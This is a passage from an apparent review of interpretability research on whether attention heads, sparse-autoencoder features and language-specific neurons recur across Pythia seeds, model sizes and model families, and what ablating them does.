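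A head with a high copy score would copy a name if it attended to one, but it may never attend to the correct name in a real sentence. So in their detailed analysis of this task, Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if ablating it also made the model worse at choosing the correct name.

### Four tasks, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

The study followed four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training.

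| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary", not "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he", not "she" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | A number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are", not "is" |

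For each task, model and saved checkpoint, the researchers used EAP-IG to score the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a corrupted prompt. In the corrupted IOI prompt, Mary gave the drink, so the right answer became "John".

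In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, together with the ability to do IOI or just before it. Pythia models process 2.1 million tokens per training step, so 2 to 8 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000 of 143,000. Successor heads, which help with the greater-than task, appeared at a similar time. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On IOI, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned at about the pace of Pythia-160M, more slowly than the models between those sizes.

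Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head until late in training. It lost that function just as head 0 in layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed level.

These changes all happened within a single training run, in which every head kept its number. A list of name-mover heads made at 20 billion tokens would have been partly wrong by 30 billion. Some of the turnover in circuits could come from the search, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that repeated searches of one model give different connections. But the copy score depends only on the model's weights, so the change in head 6 was a change in the model.

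### The same steps with different heads

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues examined IOI more closely. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small does this task, and Pythia-160M turned out to use similar steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred. In larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, also contribute.
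2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

For each step, the researchers measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected kind. If $e_h$ is the change in the model's preference for the right name when they ablate head $h$'s contribution to that step, the share is

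$$\frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{expected kind}} |e_h|}{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{all heads}} |e_h|}$$

If two name-mover heads have effects of 3 and 2 and all other heads add up to 1, the name-mover share of the total effect is 5/6, or 83%. A switch to another algorithm should lower this share, because other kinds of head would account for more of the effect.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50% at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed. For the last step, they were above 70%. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

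The researchers selected the heads again at each checkpoint, so the shares track kinds of head rather than individual heads. That is the right design for a question about algorithms. But the test for the first step was lenient, because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score could qualify. The evidence for the last step is stronger, because those heads had to pass a specific test.

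Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of heads and blocks in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation below about 0.81 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The averages also include early checkpoints, where the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little. It is still plausible that circuits grow with model size, and Tigges and colleagues think more heads share the same role in larger models.

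The study did not vary the random seed, because the original Pythia release has one training run per size. Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, so the similarity between sizes is indirect evidence that the IOI algorithm would also appear with a different seed. But with one run per size, the study can't measure how much two models of the same size would differ.

### Ten training runs at each size

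Researchers can now test this with the models released in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). *PolyPythias* adds nine training runs to the original at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

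Van der Wal and colleagues did not match heads or circuits, but they did compare the models' answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ for the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On multiple-choice science questions, kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. With four options chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4). Models with equal scores can therefore get different questions right, which is another reason not to infer shared units from shared scores.

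The release also contains three 160-million-parameter models with a serious fault. These "weight-seed" models should have the original's data order but new starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the models' weights differed from the original's at step 0 but were exact copies of the original's at step 1. To confirm that the finished models descended from those copies, they examined rows of the embedding matrix that belong to no real token. Training only shrinks these rows, and at the end they still pointed in the same direction as at step 1.

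The weight-seed models thus share the same starting weights and data order. A researcher who found the same head at the same layer and index in all of them might report recurrence across seeds, but the shared starting weights could explain it. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the ordinary 160M runs for seeds 1 to 3 have different starting weights, but did not report the same check for the other seeds or sizes.

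### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott used the nine new runs at four of the sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) to study heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He gave the models sentences from a collection of English stories and scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token:

$$\frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \dots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $A_{2,1}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the second token to the first. A score of 0.8 means the head directs 80% of its attention there.

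For every run, Trott took the highest score at each of 16 checkpoints. This score began to rise at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all 36 runs. The trajectories of two runs correlated at 0.99 on average for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks.

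These figures make the timing look more exact than it is. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when most scores were still low. Two runs that both score low early and high later will correlate strongly even if their onsets are several hundred steps apart. All the runs also used the same training recipe, so their similar onsets might partly reflect the shared learning-rate schedule. But the result agrees with earlier work on other models, which found that induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens.

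The heads' positions varied more. In the 14M models, which have six layers of four heads, the previous-token heads tended to be in either layer 3 or layer 4, which would narrow a search from 24 heads to eight. Between sizes, there was little consistency beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. Across all heads, those in later layers attended less to the preceding token on average (regression coefficient for layer depth −0.11). This trend does not measure how well two seeds agree, and Trott gives no overall figure for that. He also notes that the positional results, unlike those on timing, changed when he scored heads another way.

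### Heads that pick out a word's meaning

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found a similar pattern for a function closer to a skill. The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun like this to the word that settles its meaning. They measured how well a model separated the meanings by comparing the distance between its vectors for the noun in two sentences with people's ratings of how related the two uses were.

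In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the deciding word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the seeds differed in both their starting weights and their training batches, so either could explain the difference in layer. Rivière and Trott describe the batches as identical, which would leave only the starting weights as an explanation.

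This provides little independent support for Trott's finding about position. Both studies used the same nine 14M models, and in these sentences the word that determines the noun's meaning always comes directly before the noun. A head that attends to the preceding token would therefore score highly in both. One of the two best heads in the original Pythia-14M was such a head. It mostly attended to "of" when the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". The other head still attended to "friendly", but neither worked reliably when a verb determined the noun's meaning, as in "swung the bat".

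Pythia-410M had heads that passed all these tests. The two models have the same kind of head if the only criterion is attending to the deciding word, but a stricter test shows that the head's function is narrow in the small model and more general in the larger one.

Rivière and Trott also ablated the heads in the original 14M and 410M models, but not in the other seeds. They zeroed the matrices that determine where a head attends, and compared the damage with that from ablating control heads in the same layers. In Pythia-14M, ablating the selected heads did clearly more damage. One head mattered more early in training and the other later, much like the role changes in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, the effect was about 30 times smaller, and in the last layers it was no larger than for the control heads.

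### Seed comparisons that do not track individual heads

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a very small transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. For each prediction in a text, they computed one number per head, called a susceptibility. It is strongly negative when small changes to the head's weights that make the model worse overall also tend to make this prediction worse, in which case the head probably supports the prediction. The 16 numbers form a profile of the prediction, and the researchers mapped the predictions so that those with similar profiles lie close together.

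In all four seeds, repeated sequences, numbers, word endings and spaces each occupied similar regions of the maps, and the maps' overall shape developed similarly during training. This suggests that the four models divide the work of prediction in similar ways.

The map depends only on the distances between profiles, which stay the same if the heads are renumbered. Two models could therefore produce identical maps even if the corresponding heads all had different numbers, so similar maps do not show that head 6 does the same job in each model. The maps are also less detailed than they look, because in the main model a single direction, in which all heads respond alike, accounted for 95% of the variation at the end of training. Wang and colleagues cite more specific evidence from earlier work on the same four seeds, in which the susceptibilities for repeated sequences distinguished the induction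 circuit's heads from the rest.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of ten seeds of Pythia-410M preferred a stereotyped sentence to a matching one that reversed the stereotype. The standard deviation between seeds was only 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points on the two benchmarks. Individual types of bias varied more. On one benchmark, scores for physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points between seeds, compared with 3.94 points for the whole benchmark. Some of this variation may be noise from a small number of sentences, and the ten runs include the two unstable ones.

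The study also traced which activations cause biased preferences, but only compared them between base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training largely preserved the causal patterns. Because the two versions share starting weights, this is not evidence that a retrained model would have the same mechanism. The study compared only scores across seeds.

### What carries over when a circuit "generalises"

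Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuit analysis generalises well across training and model size. Their evidence supports this for the algorithm behind IOI, but not for reusing a list of heads, since the list changed even within one training run.

Knowing the algorithm still saves a lot of work, because researchers don't have to rediscover the mechanism in each new model. A researcher who knows that IOI depends on name-mover heads can compute a copy score for every head in a new model (384 in Pythia-410M) and then ablate the few that score highly. The timing results are less useful here because they show when a head formed, while a developer with a finished model needs to know where it is.

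It is uncertain how far this extends to other skills. Tigges and colleagues tracked the stability of the algorithm only for IOI. The gendered-pronoun and agreement tasks rely mostly on MLP blocks, so a search for heads would miss most of what matters for them. Small models can do all four tasks, and the researchers expect that harder ones might allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also studied only Pythia, so they couldn't test whether the algorithm is the same in another model family.

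The heads that recur most reliably are poor targets for removing a single skill. Induction heads contribute to both IOI and greater-than, and previous-token heads are useful for almost any text. Ablating such heads would damage many abilities at once, which is consistent with the low specificity of heads and blocks in larger models. Name-mover heads are more promising because they are the only heads studied that seem specific to tasks like IOI, but researchers have not established what they do on ordinary text.

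Heads of the same kind can also have different effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads make the model worse at IOI because they lower the probability of the correct name. In Pythia, they improve performance by lowering the probability of the wrong name. Ablating them would therefore help GPT-2 small and harm Pythia, so a developer who finds these heads in another model still has to measure the effect of ablating them there.

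## Learned features across models

Only a few percent of neurons recur when a model is retrained, and attention heads can lose their roles within a single training run. But neurons and heads may be the wrong units to compare. Two models could represent a skill by the same direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons, even if none of their neurons resemble each other.

### Three features in two neurons

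Models often have to represent more features than they have dimensions, which Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) call superposition in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The table illustrates this with two neurons, giving their activations when a text has one of three features. Activations can be negative here to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Feature of the text | Model A's neurons | Model B's neurons |
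|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.97, 0.26) |
| Sport | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.26, −0.97) |

A feature's value is the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. For French text in model A, this gives 1 for French and 0 for code and sport. If a text contains both French and code, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for each of them and 0 for sport. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel out and none of the features can be recovered. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

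Model B has the same three directions as model A, rotated by 45 degrees, so every reading is the same. But the neurons no longer have clear counterparts. If the features are equally common and occur one at a time, each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in B. Setting neuron 1 to zero in model A removes French completely. Doing the same in model B leaves French at half strength and nearly removes code. Subtracting the French direction would remove French in both models.

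### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large sample of activations. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each $d_i$ is the direction of one learned feature, and $z_i$ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. Older designs penalise the sum of the $z_i$ instead of fixing $k$. To ablate feature $i$, a researcher subtracts $z_i d_i$ from $h$ and runs the rest of the model on the result.

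A feature's index is as arbitrary as a neuron's, so features also need matching. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model have feature directions in the same space, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity, usually with a threshold of 0.7. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore far above chance, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matched features.

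Feature directions in two models cannot be compared directly because each model has its own coordinates. Researchers instead correlate the features' activations on the same text, as they do for neurons. A feature may lack a match because the other model does not have it, or because the other model's autoencoder divided up the activations differently. Researchers can measure the second effect by retraining only the autoencoder.

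### Retraining only the autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the features one to one to maximise total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing directions both gave that pairing, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight, and many of these had clear meanings.

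*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted, for each feature, how many of the other 95 had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This can be compared with the 42%, since both describe the chance of finding a feature in one other run. The 75% could be higher because the dictionary was smaller (16,384 features), the layer was different or the test was looser, since it ignored encoder weights.

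The type of autoencoder made a large difference in these GPT-2 results. "Stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

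The most stable type also reconstructed the activations worst, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose an autoencoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features affected next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation, so someone looking for a skill would mostly want the stable ones. As a control, the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Some features from these autoencoders still received plausible automatic descriptions, so a plausible description is not evidence that a feature will recur.

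Developers may be able to find stable features from a single autoencoder instead of training dozens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from six statistics of a single run on Pythia-70M. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The same classifier scored 77% on GPT-2 small, compared with 82% for one trained on GPT-2's own features. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features recurred most, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to.

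### Is there one true set of features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up activations but does not list the features the model "truly" has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$, that no small group of directions nearly cancels out, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any dictionary of the same size and sparsity must then contain the same features, apart from their numbering. A smaller dictionary that meets the same conditions would need at least $2K$ features for some inputs.

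They propose that small dictionaries contain the most common features and larger ones add rarer features. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, because the common features could persist while the rarer ones vary.

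A simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues shows how the theory's assumptions could fail. They created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Retrained autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but recovered the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so many different sets of directions describe the plane equally well. The autoencoders found the plane each time but learned different directions within it.

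Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable features from two runs spanned nearly the same subspace. However, that subspace had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains most of the instability in real models.

### Does a matched feature do the same job?

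Two features can have the same direction but be active on different inputs. Lim and colleagues checked for this in Pythia-70M and found a median activation correlation of 0.90 between matched features, so most pairs are active on the same text.

For someone who wants to remove a skill, the more important question is whether ablating either feature has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models. If ablating a feature changes the output by $\delta$ and ablating its match changes it by $\delta'$, the error is

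$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with the sums taken over 500 images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A match whose ablation had exactly the right kind of effect at half the strength would just pass.

Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% or 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. Pairs with similar weights could still fail. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed despite cosines above 0.7 for both their directions and their encoder weights. Li also tried replacing the match with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, but very few of the poorly matched features then passed. At least in image models, finding the same subspace does not guarantee that one autoencoder can reproduce an ablation from another.

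The choice of autoencoder can also affect the result of ablating a feature in a language model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues ablated features that respond to a single token, using six models and three families of autoencoder. Switching autoencoder families changed the effects more than changing scale within a family did.

### Retraining the model as well

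In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues separated the two sources of variation. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia-160M and recorded the features' activations on a million tokens. For each feature, they found the highest correlation with any feature in a second set of autoencoders. The second set came from the same model, from a Pythia trained with another seed, or from Mamba, a model of similar size without attention layers.

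| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 appeared even when the language model stayed the same, and retraining the model lowered the average by only 0.05 more. Failing to match a feature between two models is therefore weak evidence that one of them lacks it.

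The small gap between the last two rows may be slightly misleading. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba, which tends to raise the best correlation. The averages also include many features for single words or punctuation marks, which had correlations near 1. More complex features, which are closer to skills, mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

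Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba, and concluded that features are much better suited to such comparisons. But Mamba has no MLP neurons, so they had to use a different kind of activation for that model. Comparing features with neurons across two seeds of Pythia would have been fairer. Like universal neurons, matching features tended to lie at similar relative depths, with layer 6 of 12 in Pythia corresponding to about layer 12 of 24 in Mamba.

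### Similar spaces and recurring features

Some researchers compare whole sets of features instead of checking whether each feature recurs. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues paired features between models by activation correlation, then tested whether the paired directions were arranged similarly in both models. For their main measure, SVCCA, they computed the rotation and stretching that best lines up the two sets and averaged the resulting correlations. Models A and B in the two-neuron example would score 1.

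Features in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B had a similarity score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Groups of features with related meanings were also arranged similarly across models. For example, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

These scores describe only the features that remained after filtering. The researchers removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and features that shared a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, so the scores do not show how many features recur.

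Good matches between individual features do not guarantee a high SVCCA score. Lan and colleagues note that a set of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. If two models arranged their features similarly, that would help a researcher translate directions from one to the other, but to ablate a skill's feature in the second model, the researcher needs that feature's own counterpart.

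### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on two models together, so they share one dictionary and their features don't need to be matched afterwards. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one per model. Researchers first used crosscoders to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken later applied them to models from different families, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

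Crosscoder training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They found a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In tests with known features, this design found more of the model-specific features than an ordinary crosscoder, but it also produced more false positives, so features in the reserved parts still need checking.

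*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for the shared features. Half the training steps select the active features using all four models jointly, and the other half use a single model. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders. For the same piece of text, about 59 of each model's 128 most active features were common to all four models.

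Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards features that let one model's activations reconstruct another's. The agreement shows that a common dictionary can describe all four models well, but separate autoencoders might not have found the same features. The researchers also attached new models without changing the dictionary. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, the fixed features explained about 97% as much variance as the model's own autoencoder did.

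Features with the same meaning in different models can differ in how strongly they affect the output. A score for this influence had an average correlation of 0.48 between models, so Ognev and colleagues describe the functional match as partial. Activating the same feature did push all four models towards the same concept, but ablating it might not remove the same ability from each, because other features could compensate in some models.

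Some models do not fit into a shared space. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) tested candidate models before building such a space. They checked whether a linear map from each candidate could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options in Llama-3.2-3B. Each map succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time. They kept only the models with high success rates, so their good results with five models apply to models already known to be compatible.

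### A named skill, ablated in two models

Within one model, accuracy on a task can depend heavily on a few features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The earlier name-completion results for Gemma-2-2B showed that this does not hold for every task.

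*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated two features for each language in several models, which impaired the models far more on text in that language than on text in other languages. Each model had its own list of features, so the experiment shows that each of these models has language-specific features, but not that the features correspond across models.

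Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing recurrence in *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of translation. They ran the same search in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B for features that were strongly active just before a translation began and whose removal changed the model's activations in a consistent direction. They did this for four combinations of source, target and instruction language. In each model, 22 features met both criteria in all four combinations.

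The researchers then doubled or ablated each feature and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. Only one feature per model clearly improved translation when doubled and harmed it when ablated. For English to Chinese, ablating feature 5,717 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 lowered the score from 63.3 to 57.5. In Gemma 3, ablating feature 2,456 in layer 20 lowered it from 74.9 to 71.6. Both effects held in nearly all 23 language settings tested.

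Ablating another feature in Gemma 3 lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered them. The feature may be necessary for the model to work normally without specifically controlling translation. Most of the other recurring features had small or inconsistent effects, so appearing in every search was poor evidence that a feature mattered.

Even ablating the two successful features left both models able to translate. Nguyen and colleagues found these features in separate searches and did not match them to each other. One is about 40% of the way through Gemma 2, and the other is about 60% of the way through Gemma 3. No one appears to have published a test that matches a skill's features between two models and then ablates both members of each pair. These two features would be a good place to start, because checking whether they are active on the same translation prompts would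 require no new training.

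## Repeating the search and the removal in each model family

A developer who wants to remove a skill from several models can run the same search in each model and ablate the units it finds, without matching units across models. This works only if the search finds suitable units every time and ablating them does little harm to other abilities. Languages are the most studied case, because it is easy to sort text by language and to check whether a model still answers in French, for example.

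### Scoring neurons by language

Most of this work uses a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tianyi Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each neuron, researchers measure how often its activation is above zero on text in each language. Dividing these frequencies $p_l$ by their sum gives shares $q_l$ that add up to one, and the score is the entropy of the shares:

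$$q_l = \frac{p_l}{\sum_{l'} p_{l'}}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_l q_l \log q_l$$

The score is low if one language accounts for most of the neuron's activity, and highest if all languages contribute equally. The frequencies in this example are invented.

| Neuron | English | French | Hindi | Shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 | 0.86 |
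| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.39 |

Neuron A looks like a Hindi neuron, but neuron D has the same score and is almost never active. To exclude neurons like D, *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) set a minimum activation frequency at the 95th percentile and considered only neurons that reached it in at least one language. It kept the 1% to 5% of neurons with the lowest scores. Each neuron counted for every language in which it reached the minimum, so related languages could share neurons.

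The score also depends on which languages are in the comparison. Suppose the researchers add Marathi, which shares a script with Hindi, and neuron A is active on 36% of Marathi text too. The neuron's score rises from 0.39 to 0.90, although the model has not changed.

### Counts and layers in Llama, Mistral and Aya

Gurgurov and colleagues ran this search in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Cohere's Aya Expanse (8B and 32B), using up to 500 MB of text in each of 21 languages. The method keeps a fixed percentage of neurons, so how they divide between languages is more informative than the total. With the 1% cutoff, Llama had 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi, 681 for Chinese, 284 for German and only 61 for English. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, more than two thirds of each language's total. In all four models, languages with non-Latin scripts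 tended to have more neurons and shared few with the others.

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) searched three of the same models for neurons specific to 12 less common languages. With a 5% cutoff, the counts in Llama ranged from 1,150 for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh, and the relative counts were similar in Mistral and Aya. So a language with many neurons in one model will probably have many in another. The pattern for scripts was less consistent, since Georgian has its own alphabet but had the fewest neurons.

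The number of neurons found can differ between searches, even within one model. With the same 5% cutoff, the 2025 search found 5,043 Maltese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and the 2026 search found 3,015. The two searches used different text and different comparison languages, so comparisons of counts between models need to keep both the same.

The neurons were at similar depths in the four models in *Language Arithmetics*. In Llama, most were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. Earlier studies of older models, such as Llama 2, had mostly found them concentrated in the first and last layers. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the older and newer models differ in this way because of their design or training data.

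The search method may explain part of it too. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers of models including Aya Expanse 8B and LLaMA3-8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1. They also looked for "transfer neurons", which move a sentence's representation from a region specific to its language into one that all languages share, or back again. In LLaMA3-8B, they switched off the 1,000 neurons (0.2% of the total) that did most to move sentences into the shared region. Afterwards, the middle layers' representations of a sentence and its translation were hardly more alike than those of unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

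Tezuka and Inoue found similar results in their other models, and the transfer neurons were distributed similarly across layers. But some of this agreement on depth came from how they searched. They searched only layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move sentences into the shared region, and only layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move them out.

Two models with language neurons at similar depths can still differ in how they select an output language. Gurgurov and colleagues converted the residual stream into token scores after every layer to see which language the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama and Mistral, the choice of language became less certain from about layer 20 onwards, whereas in both Aya models it started out uncertain and became clearer towards the end.

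### What ablating language neurons does

To test what the neurons do in Llama, Gurgurov and colleagues asked it 70 questions in English while switching off the neurons of one widely used language after another. Without its English neurons, the model answered only a few questions in Spanish, French or Russian. As they switched off more languages, the answers shifted towards Russian, Arabic and Chinese, but some stayed in English. Mistral behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of fallback languages. The weak effect for English is unsurprising, since even the 5% cutoff gave only 151 English neurons.

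In another test, they tried to make Llama answer simple questions in a different language from the one in the question. Activating the target language's neurons worked 43.3% of the time. Switching off the question language's neurons as well raised this to 55.4%. Both experiments suggest that the neurons help select the output language, but neither shows whether removing them makes the model lose its knowledge of a language.

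Tests of comprehension come closer to that. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on two tasks in English and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, it answers a question about a passage. The table shows scores before and after they set the test language's LAPE neurons to zero.

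| Task and language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI accuracy, Vietnamese | 80.5 → 79.8 | 80.5 → 79.2 |
| XNLI accuracy, Hindi | 75.0 → 74.4 | 76.1 → 74.9 |
| XNLI accuracy, Urdu | 70.0 → 68.5 | 66.8 → 66.9 |
| XQuAD F1, Vietnamese | 73.5 → 69.2 | 74.6 → 45.0 |
| XQuAD F1, Hindi | 64.1 → 49.9 | 66.9 → 51.7 |
| XQuAD F1, Chinese | 77.5 → 63.2 | 74.9 → 53.3 |

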